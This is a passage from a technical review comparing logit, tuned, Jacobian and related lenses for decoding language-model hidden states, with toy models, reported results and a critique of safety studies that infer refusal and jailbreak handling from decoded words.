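Another experiment by Belrose and colleagues comes closer to testing individual readings. They decoded the output vectors of MLP neurons, scored the resulting words for toxicity with an automated classifier, and switched off the neurons whose word lists scored as most toxic. In OPT-125M, switching off 20 neurons cut the toxicity rate of the model's text from 0.50 to 0.43 when they chose the neurons with the logit lens, and to 0.39 with the tuned lens. In four other small models, the toxicity rate did not fall significantly. A toxic word list was therefore a useful guide to a neuron's effect in only one of the five models.

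### Translation or prediction

A further objection is that a lens trained to match the model's output may predict what the later layers will compute instead of decoding what the hidden state already contains. Belrose and colleagues defend their loss by arguing that its target is the model's own output, not the true next word, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning more than the model has learned. But the model's output includes the work of the later layers, so the lens can still lower its loss by predicting that work.

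Suppose an early hidden state encodes only that a request concerns explosives, and the model computes its refusal many layers later. If most such requests in the tuned lens's training data end in refusal, the lens can learn to predict "Sorry" from the topic alone. Its output would then predict the response well, but a researcher who took it as evidence that the model had already computed the refusal would date the refusal many layers too early. The lens is an affine map, so it can't reproduce everything the later layers do, but it can learn any shortcut that a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates captures.

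The difference between translation and prediction is not always clear, even in principle. In the first toy model, the early layer might use coordinate 2 to store "refuse", in which case the lens is translating. Or it might use coordinate 2 to store "this request is dangerous", which the later layers turn into a refusal, in which case the lens is predicting. The states, outputs and best lens are the same in both cases, but an intervention could help to tell them apart. If coordinate 2 stands for danger, raising it should also change the model's answer when someone asks whether the request is dangerous.

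A lens transferred from a base model can partly test whether an early "Sorry" reflects a shortcut the lens learned from the chat model's refusals. The LLaMA lens was not trained on Vicuna's outputs, so it can't have learned from them which topics Vicuna refuses. If it still decodes "Sorry" early in Vicuna, that shortcut is not the explanation, though the lens could have learned a similar association from ordinary text.

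The second toy model shows a related problem. There, the final score for "refuse" is three times coordinate 3, and coordinate 1 holds only a leftover copy of that score. If the two always match in the training data, a lens can compute the score as

$$z_{\text{refuse}} = a\,h_1 + 3(1-a)\,h_3$$

for any number $a$, because substituting $h_1 = 3h_3$ always gives $3h_3$. Every such lens matches the model perfectly on the training data, and the loss is zero for all of them. They differ only when an experimenter changes one coordinate without the other. The table gives the probability of "refuse" for the state $(3, 0, 1)$.

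| | Unchanged | Coordinate 1 erased | Coordinate 3 erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens with $a = 1$ | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Lens with $a = 0.5$ | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Lens with $a = 0$ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Model's output | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Only the lens with $a = 0$ responds as the model does, but the method, if anything, favours $a = 1$. Training starts from the logit lens, which reads coordinate 1 and already has zero loss, so training does not change it. Causal basis extraction would expose the mistake in this small model, because coordinate 1 would have a large influence on the lens and none on the output. In a large model, the same mistake could go unnoticed if it concerned a rare behaviour.

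### Common and rare words in early layers

The two lenses give very different words in early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) decoded the layers of four models on Wikipedia passages and sorted the top tokens by frequency. With the tuned lens, more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B were among the ten most frequent in the corpus, such as "the", compared with 33% at the output. About 80% of these early top tokens changed by the last layer.

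With the logit lens, rare tokens dominated the early layers instead. Gupta and colleagues think this is probably because there are so many of them. In GPT-2, 98% of the vocabulary lies outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens, so a readout with no useful information will usually show one of these rarer tokens. An unusual word such as "danger" in an early logit-lens readout may therefore be there only by chance.

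Gupta and colleagues interpret the tuned-lens result as a fact about the models. On their account, early layers have little context to work with and so put forward the most common words, which later layers replace. An alternative explanation is that the hidden state contains little that the lens can use, and the lens itself supplies the common words from what it learned in training. Gupta and colleagues made three arguments against this:

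- Averaged over prompts, the tuned lens gave common tokens about the same probability in early layers as the model did at the output. The logit lens gave them far too little.
- They retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers.
- The lenses for all layers have the same loss, but common tokens dominate only in the early ones.

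These arguments rule out a fixed preference for common words, but not the alternative explanation. A lens that ignored the prompt and always gave the average distribution would pass the first test perfectly, and its top token would always be very common. In the second test, the other common words kept their full weight, and a map that raises them may also raise "the" if their output directions are similar. The third observation also fits a lens that falls back on word frequencies wherever the hidden state contains little information it can use. A more direct test would swap in the hidden state from an unrelated prompt. If "the" stayed on top, its rank would be little evidence about the state being decoded.

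Belrose and colleagues also found evidence that the tuned lens contributes to what it displays. They used each lens to decode directions from the attention weights of a small Pythia model into lists of words, then scored each list by how similar its words were in meaning. The average score was 0.116 with the logit lens and 0.167 with the tuned lens. After they shuffled the weights, which destroyed whatever the directions had encoded, the averages fell to 0.070 and 0.116. Meaningless directions therefore scored as high with the tuned lens as real ones did with the logit lens. A list of related words is weak evidence that a direction encodes something unless the researcher also knows what the lens produces from shuffled weights.

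Common words are prominent in early layers, so a study that uses a word such as "I" as its sign of refusal can mistake this prominence for refusal. An early tuned-lens readout of "I" on a harmful prompt supports a claim about refusal only if "I" ranks lower on harmless prompts at the same layer.

Accuracy is another way to compare the lenses at early layers. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) measured how often each lens's top token was the true next token, using about 205,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers numbered from 0.

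| Decoded after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| Layer 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| Layer 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Layer 11 (output) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The tuned lens is better at every layer before the last, by up to 8.2 percentage points. The logit lens's poor results in early layers therefore understate what the hidden states contain.

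But the tuned lens does not make the early layers reliable. Before any layer has run, its 3.5% accuracy is no better than always answering "the", which makes up 4% to 5% of tokens in Gupta and colleagues' Wikipedia data. At layer 6, its accuracy is still less than half of the model's final accuracy. For most tokens that GPT-2 Small eventually gets right, the logit lens probably fails in these layers because a linear map can't find the answer in the hidden state yet, not because the lens reads the answer in the wrong directions.

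Balogh also recorded the layer at which the correct token first became the tuned lens's top prediction. This happened at some layer for 47% of tokens, but the final accuracy was only 39%. So for at least 8% of tokens, the correct token was the top prediction at some layer but not at the end. Some of these matches may be accidental, since a lens that favours common words will often be right by chance. In either case, a word's first appearance as the top prediction is a poor indication that the model's prediction is fixed.

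### Does the choice of lens change the conclusion?

Using a better lens often doesn't change a study's main result. In Balogh's data, both lenses show slow gains in the early layers, faster gains in layers 7 to 9, and a final adjustment. The tuned lens raises the early part of the curve but hardly changes its shape.

Chlenski and colleagues measured how closely pairs of models agreed, at each depth, on the difference in score between "true" and "false", and on how that difference changed when a sentence was deleted from the prompt. Agreement emerged about halfway through the network. Replacing the logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 prompts made no significant difference, though this was an exploratory check with a single training run. Their measure, a squared correlation, may also be insensitive to the choice of lens. It stays the same if a lens adds a constant to every score or doubles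 them all, so some of the errors that the tuned lens corrects would not have affected it.

Results about individual layers depend more on the choice of lens. Belrose and colleagues measured *prediction depth*, the layer after which the top answer stops changing, for multiple-choice questions in Pythia 12B. They compared it with how late in training the model settled on its answer to the same question, on the theory that hard questions take longer by both measures. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 tasks. With the logit lens, it was negative on two of them. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was −0.34 with the logit lens and 0.59 with the tuned lens, so a researcher would have drawn opposite conclusions depending on the lens. The logit lens gave the stronger correlation on three tasks, though.

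Gupta and colleagues used an intervention to check a layer they had found with the tuned lens. They gave models multiple-choice questions with the options A to D, and defined a transition as the first layer where those four letters were the tuned lens's top four predictions. They then took the hidden state at the answer position from a different task, in which the model labels a text "positive" or "negative", and copied it into the multiple-choice run. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a later one.

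In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, this switch happened close to the transition the lens had indicated, but in Llama3-8B it happened much earlier. The tuned lens showed most of the options by then, but other words, such as a lower-case version of an option, held some of the top places and delayed the transition. The definition failed because it required an exact list of words, and any study with a fixed list of refusal words runs the same risk. Even in the three successful cases, the experiment shows only when the model commits to a kind of answer, not when it chooses B over C.

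### Do concepts keep their directions?

The case for the matrix $A_\ell$ rests on basis mismatch, meaning that a concept lies along different directions at different layers. Changes in covariance across layers are only indirect evidence for this. Suppose "danger" has the same direction at every layer, but early layers mostly represent grammar and late layers mostly add predictions. The directions with the most variation would still change with depth. The tuned lens's better predictions are not decisive either, because some of the improvement comes from the constant $b_\ell$ and some may come from predicting what later layers compute.

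Other results from Belrose and colleagues suggest that any change in the directions from one layer to the next is gradual. A tuned lens trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a small loss of accuracy. When they removed the layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time, only the first was crucial, and removing any other barely affected the model's predictions. If each layer rearranged the directions for the next, removing one should have made the predictions much worse.

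They also compared each layer's update with the direction that would most reduce the error of the decoded state. At every layer, at least 95% of updates pointed slightly towards lower error, which is some evidence that even early layers partly use the output layer's representation. The alignment was far stronger than chance, but the cosine similarity never exceeded 0.05, so most of each update lay in other directions.

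The strongest evidence against a large mismatch comes from Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), they cite Belrose and colleagues as one source of the view that representations change from layer to layer, and they test that view on individual MLP neurons. As they explain in *Part 2* (2026), a neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires, so its output can be moved to another layer to test whether it still means the same thing. They found that it keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and concluded that neurons write in an approximately fixed basis.

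This is better evidence about basis mismatch than covariance is, because it follows specific directions rather than the overall pattern of variation. But it leaves out what attention writes to the residual stream, and in Oskin's small models attention's updates were nearly at right angles to the output. A basis that stays fixed across most layers could also still differ from the one the unembedding uses. Shone and Dunlap interpret the neurons' vectors with the Jacobian lens, which transforms them before decoding.

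The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. Concepts may keep their directions through most of the network and change them only near the end, where Belrose and colleagues saw the sharpest change in covariance. The logit lens would then make similar errors throughout the middle layers, so a change in its readout between adjacent middle layers would usually mean that the model had added or removed something.

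If that is right, a single translation should work for all the middle layers. Belrose and colleagues' transfer results only partly fit this. Using one layer's translation at another generally lost little accuracy, but the loss was larger between layers with less similar covariance (a Spearman correlation of −0.78). The directions that represent concepts may change between layers, or each tuned lens may have learned shortcuts specific to its own layer, which would fail elsewhere even if the directions stayed the same.

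## The Jacobian lens and independent tests of it

The tuned lens learns its map from the model's outputs, so it can pick up any regularity that helps to predict them. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026, has no such training target. They compute its map from the model's later layers by measuring how small changes to a hidden state affect the model's later outputs. They aimed to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not those words are about to appear in its output. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the readouts included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the reply.

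### Building the lens

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. Add a small vector $\delta$ to it and run the remaining layers. The final hidden state changes at position $t$, and attention carries the change to later positions as well. At any position $t' \geq t$, the change is approximately

$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta.$$

The *Jacobian* is the matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in coordinate $i$ of the final state per unit change in coordinate $j$ of the intermediate state. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives these derivatives without perturbing the state.

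A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to voice a concept with the particular use it makes of that concept in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues wanted only the general tendency, so they averaged over starting positions, over present and future target positions, and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens of ordinary text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \geq t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

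The lens applies this one matrix to any hidden state from layer $\ell$ and then decodes as usual:

$$\mathrm{JLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

For Sonnet 4.5, the effects were measured at the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts.

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix $I$, the formula becomes the logit lens. The final state at position $t$ is the intermediate state plus the later updates $u_k$, so its Jacobian is

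$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} = I + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \frac{\partial u_{k,t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

The Jacobian reduces to the identity if later updates do not respond to changes in the state and those changes do not affect later positions. The J-lens replaces this assumption with a measured average response.

Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens (J-lens) has no constant term. An update that is the same on every prompt has a derivative of zero, so the J-lens can't correct the bias that such updates cause.

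The second toy model from the discussion of the decoding formula shows what the derivative adds. Coordinate 1 of the early state is the score for "refuse", but the later layers overwrite it with three times coordinate 3. The Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column is all zeros because changing coordinate 1 has no effect on the output. The first row, $(0, 0, 3)$, is the J-lens direction for "refuse", so the lens reads "refuse" from coordinate 3 alone. For the state $(3, 0, 1)$, it gives "refuse" a probability of 0.95. Erasing coordinate 1 leaves this at 0.95, and erasing coordinate 3 lowers it to 0.50, exactly as in the model. Unlike the tuned lens, the derivative can separate the two coordinates, because it measures the effect of changing one while holding the other fixed.

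### What the average hides

That toy model is linear, so its Jacobian is the same on every prompt, but a real model's Jacobian depends on the context. Suppose coordinate 3 now encodes that the user is a nurse. It raises the final score for "refuse" by 3 in requests to forge a prescription and lowers it by 3 in questions about safe doses. If the two contexts are equally common in the text used to build the lens, the effects cancel, and coordinate 3 has zero weight in the direction for "refuse". For the state $(0, 0, 1)$ in a forgery request, the model refuses with probability 0.95, but the J-lens gives 0.50.

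The lens is also inaccurate when the mixture is uneven. If 60% of the contexts are forgery requests, the average effect is $0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 3 = 0.6$. The lens then gives "refuse" a probability of 0.65 in both kinds of context, though the true values are 0.95 for forgery requests and 0.05 for the rest.

The lens might still show "nurse", since the same coordinate would make the model more likely to say that word whenever it talks about the user. The averaging is meant to keep the name of a concept and discard how the model uses it in a particular case, so the lens output alone can't show that the concept caused a refusal.

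### Recovering a known intermediate step

To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. One set included prompts such as "the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun", which requires the concept "Mars". The other sets covered associations, questions in several languages, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming couplets, and misspelled words. A lens succeeded at level $k$ if it ranked the concept in its top $k$ tokens at any layer, at one position chosen in advance. The overall score combines success rates across values of $k$.

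The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on the two-step questions and the associations and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and on the associations and couplets it recovered almost nothing. In those two sets, the lens is applied at a full stop or a line break, where the next token gives little information about the content.

On the planet question, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at increasing depth. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but gave meaningless fragments below layer 58. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers. The tuned lens result is an example, in a large model, of the concern about prediction described in the previous section.

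A lens scores well on these tests for finding the right word, with no penalty for ranking wrong words alongside it. The experimenters also knew which word to look for. A researcher investigating safety usually does not know this, and has to decide which of the top 20 words at many layers and positions mean anything. High scores therefore support the claim that the J-lens can find a concept that is present, but they give little reason to trust any one unexpected word it produces.

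Another of their experiments shows that the lens can display words the model has not individually represented. Sonnet 4.5 read lists of 80 words, and the researchers decoded the state at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words already read were in the top 25 at any layer. When all the words were animals, nearly all of them appeared after the model had read the first few, including animals it had not yet read. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents the category and that the lens displays it as individual members. By the same reasoning, a readout with "lie", "trick" and "deceive" may reflect the general topic of dishonesty rather than a plan to do any of them.

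The order reverses on next-token prediction. The tuned lens agrees best with the model's output at every depth, while the J-lens diverges from that output more than even the logit lens does through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage because they want to see the intermediate steps, not the output. But it also makes a J-lens readout poor evidence for a prediction claim, so a study that uses one to forecast refusals has to test the forecast separately.

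### Layers where the readouts make sense

The J-lens is noisy and mostly uninterpretable in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. Coherent concepts appear from about layer 38 to layer 92, which Barez and colleagues give as roughly 38% to 92% of the network's depth. Comparing the lenses divides the network into four bands.

| Layers | J-lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Noise | Noise | Logit-lens readout plus a constant |
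| 38–58 | Begins to show intermediate concepts | Mostly fails | Predicts the output |
| 62–92 | Shows intermediate concepts | Shows many of the same concepts | Predicts the output |
| Last few | Next token | Next token | Next token |

Gupta and colleagues found common words such as "the" at the top of the tuned lens's early readouts and took them as the model's own first guesses. Results from the first band suggest instead that the lens supplies these words itself. In Sonnet 4.5, the lens's learned matrix has almost no effect in the early layers, and when Gurnee and colleagues removed the learned constant, the readouts became nearly identical to those of the logit lens. The tuned lens's advantage in these layers therefore comes from a term that is the same for every prompt. Gupta and colleagues studied different models, so it would be useful to repeat the check on those.

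The J-lens undermines older work less in the third band, where the two lenses increasingly agree and Gurnee and colleagues call the logit lens very useful in practice. A logit-lens finding from late-middle layers may well hold under the J-lens, but a finding from the second band, or a claim that a concept is absent there, is much less secure.

How much the correction matters also depends on the model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines models that pass the hidden state through the same layers repeatedly. One model describes a boot striking a "sphere" while avoiding the word "ball". At layer 42, the J-lens gives the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens shows fragments of punctuation at about 0.001. In another looped model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens shows the right word throughout, though weakly, and the J-lens mainly makes it stand out more.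 These are single examples chosen for illustration, but they suggest that the basis mismatch is large in some models and slight in others.

### Results from other teams

Anthropic asked the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda to review the work publicly. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model, and accepts that the J-lens improves on the logit lens. He expects the J-lens to produce many false positives and to miss concepts, and recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses.

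The evidence that models answer some questions in two steps was less clear in Qwen than in Sonnet 4.5. For a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might find "France" first and then "Paris", or it might combine a general association with France with the request for a capital, without a separate intermediate step. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept in the middle layers changed the answer more often than swapping the answer itself did, which favours the two-step account. On some of the Qwen prompts that Nanda checked, the two swaps were about equally effective.

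Gurnee and colleagues tested a version of the J-lens that measures effects only at the current position, and it did only slightly better than the logit lens. Nanda concludes that most of the J-lens's measured gain over the logit lens comes from including future positions. This makes sense for a sentence such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". By the token "Jordan", the model has already retrieved "basketball" along with much else about Jordan. "Basketball" is unlikely to come next, so a lens based on the next token tends to miss it, but it is quite likely to come soon.

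That conclusion may understate how much correcting for basis mismatch helps. The tests count a concept as found if it appears at any layer, and most intermediate concepts are still present in late layers, where the logit lens works well. According to the review, Gurnee and colleagues report that even the current-position version gives visibly better readouts in earlier layers, an improvement this scoring would mostly not capture.

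The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens is smaller in absolute terms on small models. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter with code for repeating the comparison on Qwen3.5-0.8B, finds that most of the improvement is in the middle layers. Both lenses scored far below a perfect score of 1, but the J-lens scored higher, with 0.039 against the logit lens's 0.031 on couplets and 0.053 against 0.003 on associations.

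In an independent reimplementation on GPT-2, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens. Across 60 prompts, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher at all 11 layers of GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium. In the early layers of the small model, the J-lens typically ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1st and 43rd throughout. The code seems sound. Setting the matrix to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed derivatives matched the effects of real perturbations to within about one part in a million. Fitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made no difference.

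But the J-lens is not meant to do best on next-token rank. Gurnee and colleagues also found it worse than the logit lens at next-token prediction in Sonnet 4.5, though better at recovering intermediate concepts, so the GPT-2 result is consistent with theirs. The logit lens also works better on GPT-2 than on some other models, which leaves less for a correction to improve.

A second GPT-2 test is harder to dismiss because it measured the probability each lens gave to the tokens up to five positions ahead, which is closer to what the J-lens averages over. In the small model, the J-lens was worse at every distance, by 8 to 9 nats of log-probability. In the medium model, the gap grew from 5.0 nats for the first token to 7.3 for the fifth. Log-probability heavily penalises a lens for assigning high probability to a word that never appears in the text, such as an unspoken intermediate concept,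 so the test still doesn't measure how well a lens recovers these concepts. It does suggest that J-lens probabilities on GPT-2 can't be used to forecast what the text will contain.

The same experiments show that one lens can easily outperform another on next-token rank for the wrong reason. The J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers after all but the largest 1% of the matrix's entries were set to zero. But across 60 prompts it produced only nine different top tokens, all generic filler such as commas and spaces, which are often right by chance.

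### When an average derivative is the best linear readout

The J-lens takes slopes measured at many points and applies their average to a whole hidden state. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, work out when this gives the same result as fitting the best straight line. Let $y$ be the average final state over present and future positions. The matrix that best predicts $y$ from $h$, judged by squared error, is

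$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(y, h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

They treat $y$ as a smooth function $f(h)$ and let $p(h)$ be the probability density of the hidden states. Integration by parts then relates the average Jacobian to the density:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\,\nabla \log p(h)^\top\big].$$

If the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then $\nabla \log p(h) = -\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)$, and the right-hand side becomes $W^*$. The average Jacobian is then exactly the least-squares slope, even if $f$ is strongly curved.

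The function $f(h) = h^3$ shows how much the distribution of $h$ matters when comparing the average derivative with the least-squares slope. If $h$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative is $\mathbb{E}[3h^2] = 3$, and the least-squares slope is $\mathbb{E}[h^4]/\mathbb{E}[h^2] = 3$. If $h$ is always close to 1 or −1, the average derivative is still about 3 because it measures only how steep the curve is near those two points. The least-squares slope is about 1, because $f(h)$ rises from about −1 to about 1 as $h$ does.

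Real hidden states are unlikely to be Gaussian, because a few outlier coordinates dominate their variation in models such as Pythia 12B. A second source of error is that even the best linear approximation can't follow a curved function. Yan and colleagues found that both errors shrink in Qwen3-8B as the decoded layer gets closer to the output. They suggest this explains the noisy readouts from early layers.

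Their theorem seems to conflict with Nanda's explanation of why the J-lens outperforms a lens fitted by regression. Nanda argues that regression captures whatever a concept usually leads to, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative, on this account, reflects a change too small to trigger those computations. But for Gaussian states the regression and derivative slopes are equal, so the size of the change can't be the whole explanation.

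The J-lens and the tuned lens can differ when the theorem's conditions don't hold. The theorem requires the covariance matrix to have an inverse, which excludes the second toy model, where coordinates 1 and 3 always match. It also treats the final states as a function of one hidden state, while in a real model they depend on the states at other positions too. Suppose an earlier position records that a request is dangerous, and the state being decoded tends to occur alongside that record but doesn't cause the refusal. Regression would attribute the coming refusal to the decoded state, but the derivative would not, because it holds the other positions fixed. This gives the J-lens an advantage over the tuned lens for testing claims about where a refusal arises.

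However, the published comparison does not isolate this advantage, because the tuned lens learns to match the next-token distribution at the current position, while the J-lens also averages over future positions. A regression fitted to the same future states would show how much of the difference comes from using derivatives.

Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of the pairs of starting and target positions dominates the average because their Jacobians are much larger than the rest. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or its neighbours, and others involve a few influential positions. The researchers rebuilt the lens for Qwen3-8B from only the strongest 20% of pairs and counted the layers and positions where a known intermediate concept ranked in the top ten. The average count rose from 18.7 to 22.1. It fell to 16.5 with only the strongest 1%, and none of the filters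 helped on two-step factual questions.

Using only the current position gave an average count of 17.1, and using only future positions gave 15.0. Either part alone therefore finds most of the concepts that the full J-lens does. This complicates Nanda's conclusion about future positions but does not refute it, because Yan and colleagues did not include the logit lens in the comparison. How much each part adds to the logit lens in Qwen3-8B is still unknown.

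### Corrections for the early layers

The noise in early layers could mean that they contain nothing the model could put into words, or that the J-lens fails to find it. *R-Lens: Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers* (2026) provides evidence for the second explanation. The R-lens uses the same formula and the same averaging but changes how backpropagation passes through each layer, on the theory that errors build up on the way back from the output. The changes come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for dividing credit for an output among the parts of a network. There are three for standard models:

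- The R-lens treats the divisor in each normalisation step as a fixed number.
- The activation function in many MLPs, SiLU, multiplies an input $z$ by a factor that itself depends on $z$. The R-lens holds the factor fixed.
- These MLPs also multiply two signals together. An ordinary derivative gives each signal full credit for the product, so the R-lens gives each of them half.

The R-lens made relevant words readable at much earlier layers than the J-lens did. At "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" ranked highly at layer 2 with the R-lens and layer 14 with the J-lens. At "Jordan", "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the J-lens. At the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens did not recover it at any layer. Averaged over the test sets, the R-lens did better on every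 model except the smallest of each type. The gap was widest on the largest model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

Safety researchers should therefore be cautious about using a concept's first appearance in a J-lens readout to infer when the model first represents it. If researchers found "harm" at layer 14 and concluded that the model does not recognise harm before then, they could be wrong by a dozen layers. The appearance of "Japan" at layer 2 on the word "sushi" also does not show that the model has begun to work out the answer, since it may be only an association with the word just read.

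With the three rules in place, the matrix is no longer the derivative of anything the model computes, so the R-lens, unlike the J-lens, can't be said to measure first-order effects on the output. Its support has to come from experiments. In nearly all models, erasing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept reduced accuracy on 30 two-step questions more than erasing the J-lens or logit-lens direction did.

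Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, keep the R-lens rules but change the averaging. The J-lens gives all token positions equal weight, although some contribute very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens sorts the hidden states at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines these with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. A final filter removes tokens that tend to appear for no good reason. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, though Anthropic presents the update as preliminary work.

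The J++ lens merges the clusters into one matrix per layer, so it would still average over the nurse's two kinds of request, even though the clusters could have separated contexts where a concept has opposite effects. Learning the weights also brings back some of the risk that the J-lens avoided by having no training target. A lens chosen because its readouts look sensible may produce sensible-looking readouts even where the hidden state is not sensible, and only testing the lens on prompts that were not used to choose the weights can reveal this.

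With so many variants, the choice of test matters more. Yan and colleagues used the same six kinds of task as Gurnee and colleagues, and the R-lens tests cover five of them. A lens that adds plausible but wrong words could do well on all of these. WorkspaceBench is a newer benchmark for this family of lenses. The guide *the logit lens zoo*, by the pseudonymous blogger mischief (2026), recommends the benchmark's account of what such a lens should be able to do. The guide itself defines a lens loosely, as something whose output is "somewhat human-interpretable" and only "maybe causally relevant".

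### An average effect and a single case

The J-lens is closer to causal evidence than the other two lenses because its map comes from the effects of changes rather than from correlations. But those effects were measured in 1,000 other texts, so the readout for a new hidden state is a prediction of what that state would lead to if its context behaved like the average one. This prediction isn't tested by changing that state and observing what the model does.

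The forecast can fail even in a typical context, because a derivative measures only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the later layers give "refuse" a score of 3 whenever coordinate 3 is above 0.5, and a score of 0 otherwise. When the coordinate is 1, changing it slightly has no effect on the score, so the derivative is zero. If the coordinate is almost never right at the threshold in other contexts, the average derivative is also close to zero, and the J-lens gives "refuse" a probability of about 0.50. Yet erasing the coordinate would lower the model's probability of refusing from 0.95 to 0.50.

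A causal claim is also about what would have happened without one part of the hidden state, such as a recognition of harm. The readout comes from multiplying the map by the whole state, so it does not make that comparison. The comparison requires an experiment on the prompt itself, and the result can contradict the readout. In a task from *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), the J-lens showed "but", "incorrectly" and "instead" at the key position, all plausible signs that the model was about to reject something. The model's acceptance rate was 0.467. Swapping the part of the hidden state that J-lens directions could express left the rate between 0.450 and 0.467, while swapping the remainder reduced it to zero. A random change of the same size to the remainder reduced the rate only to 0.350, so most of the effect came from specific information that the J-lens did not display.

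## Safety studies that decode layers without intervening

Many safety studies run a model on two kinds of prompt, decode its layers into word lists with the logit lens, and interpret the differences between the lists. Barez and colleagues call the lens "fundamentally correlational" because it doesn't test what role the decoded words play in the model's computation. Decoding alone can support a presence claim but not a causal claim. It can also support a prediction claim if the study compares the decoded words with what the model then does on the same prompts.

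The four studies below, from 2024 to 2026, draw conclusions about refusal, jailbreak defences, written reasoning and attacks on images. Three of them also run interventions, but all four rely heavily on the lens to explain what happens inside the model.

### Negative words before a refusal

Zhou and colleagues studied base and chat models from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Because their classifiers did about equally well on base and chat models, they concluded that models learn ethical concepts before safety training, and that safety training then connects those concepts to the "emotion" words in the middle layers.

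A control in Zhou and colleagues' appendix weakens the claim about ethical concepts. The same classifiers could tell the normal prompts written by GPT-4 from those written by Claude 3 Opus with about 95% accuracy, averaged over layers, although all of these prompts were harmless and covered similar topics. Claude's prompts were longer, at 13.9 tokens on average against 9.8, but Zhou and colleagues could not establish whether length explained the result. This strengthens the concern that the classifiers separated harmful from normal prompts by style.

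Zhou and colleagues' evidence on jailbreaks has a similar weakness. Their classifiers, trained on three classes (normal, harmful and jailbreak), reached at least 97% accuracy by layer 5, which they took as a sign that the model's early layers still represent jailbreaks as harmful. But the jailbreaks came from three automated methods, and a classifier trained on labelled examples can learn to recognise their style. It would be more informative to train only on plain harmful and normal prompts and then test how the classifier labels the jailbreaks.

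The decoded words add some information to the classifier results. In layers 16 to 24, they differed between harmful and normal prompts in the chat models, while in the base models words such as "answer" appeared for both. Safety training therefore seems to have changed the words decoded from the middle layers, although the base models also received their prompts in a different format.

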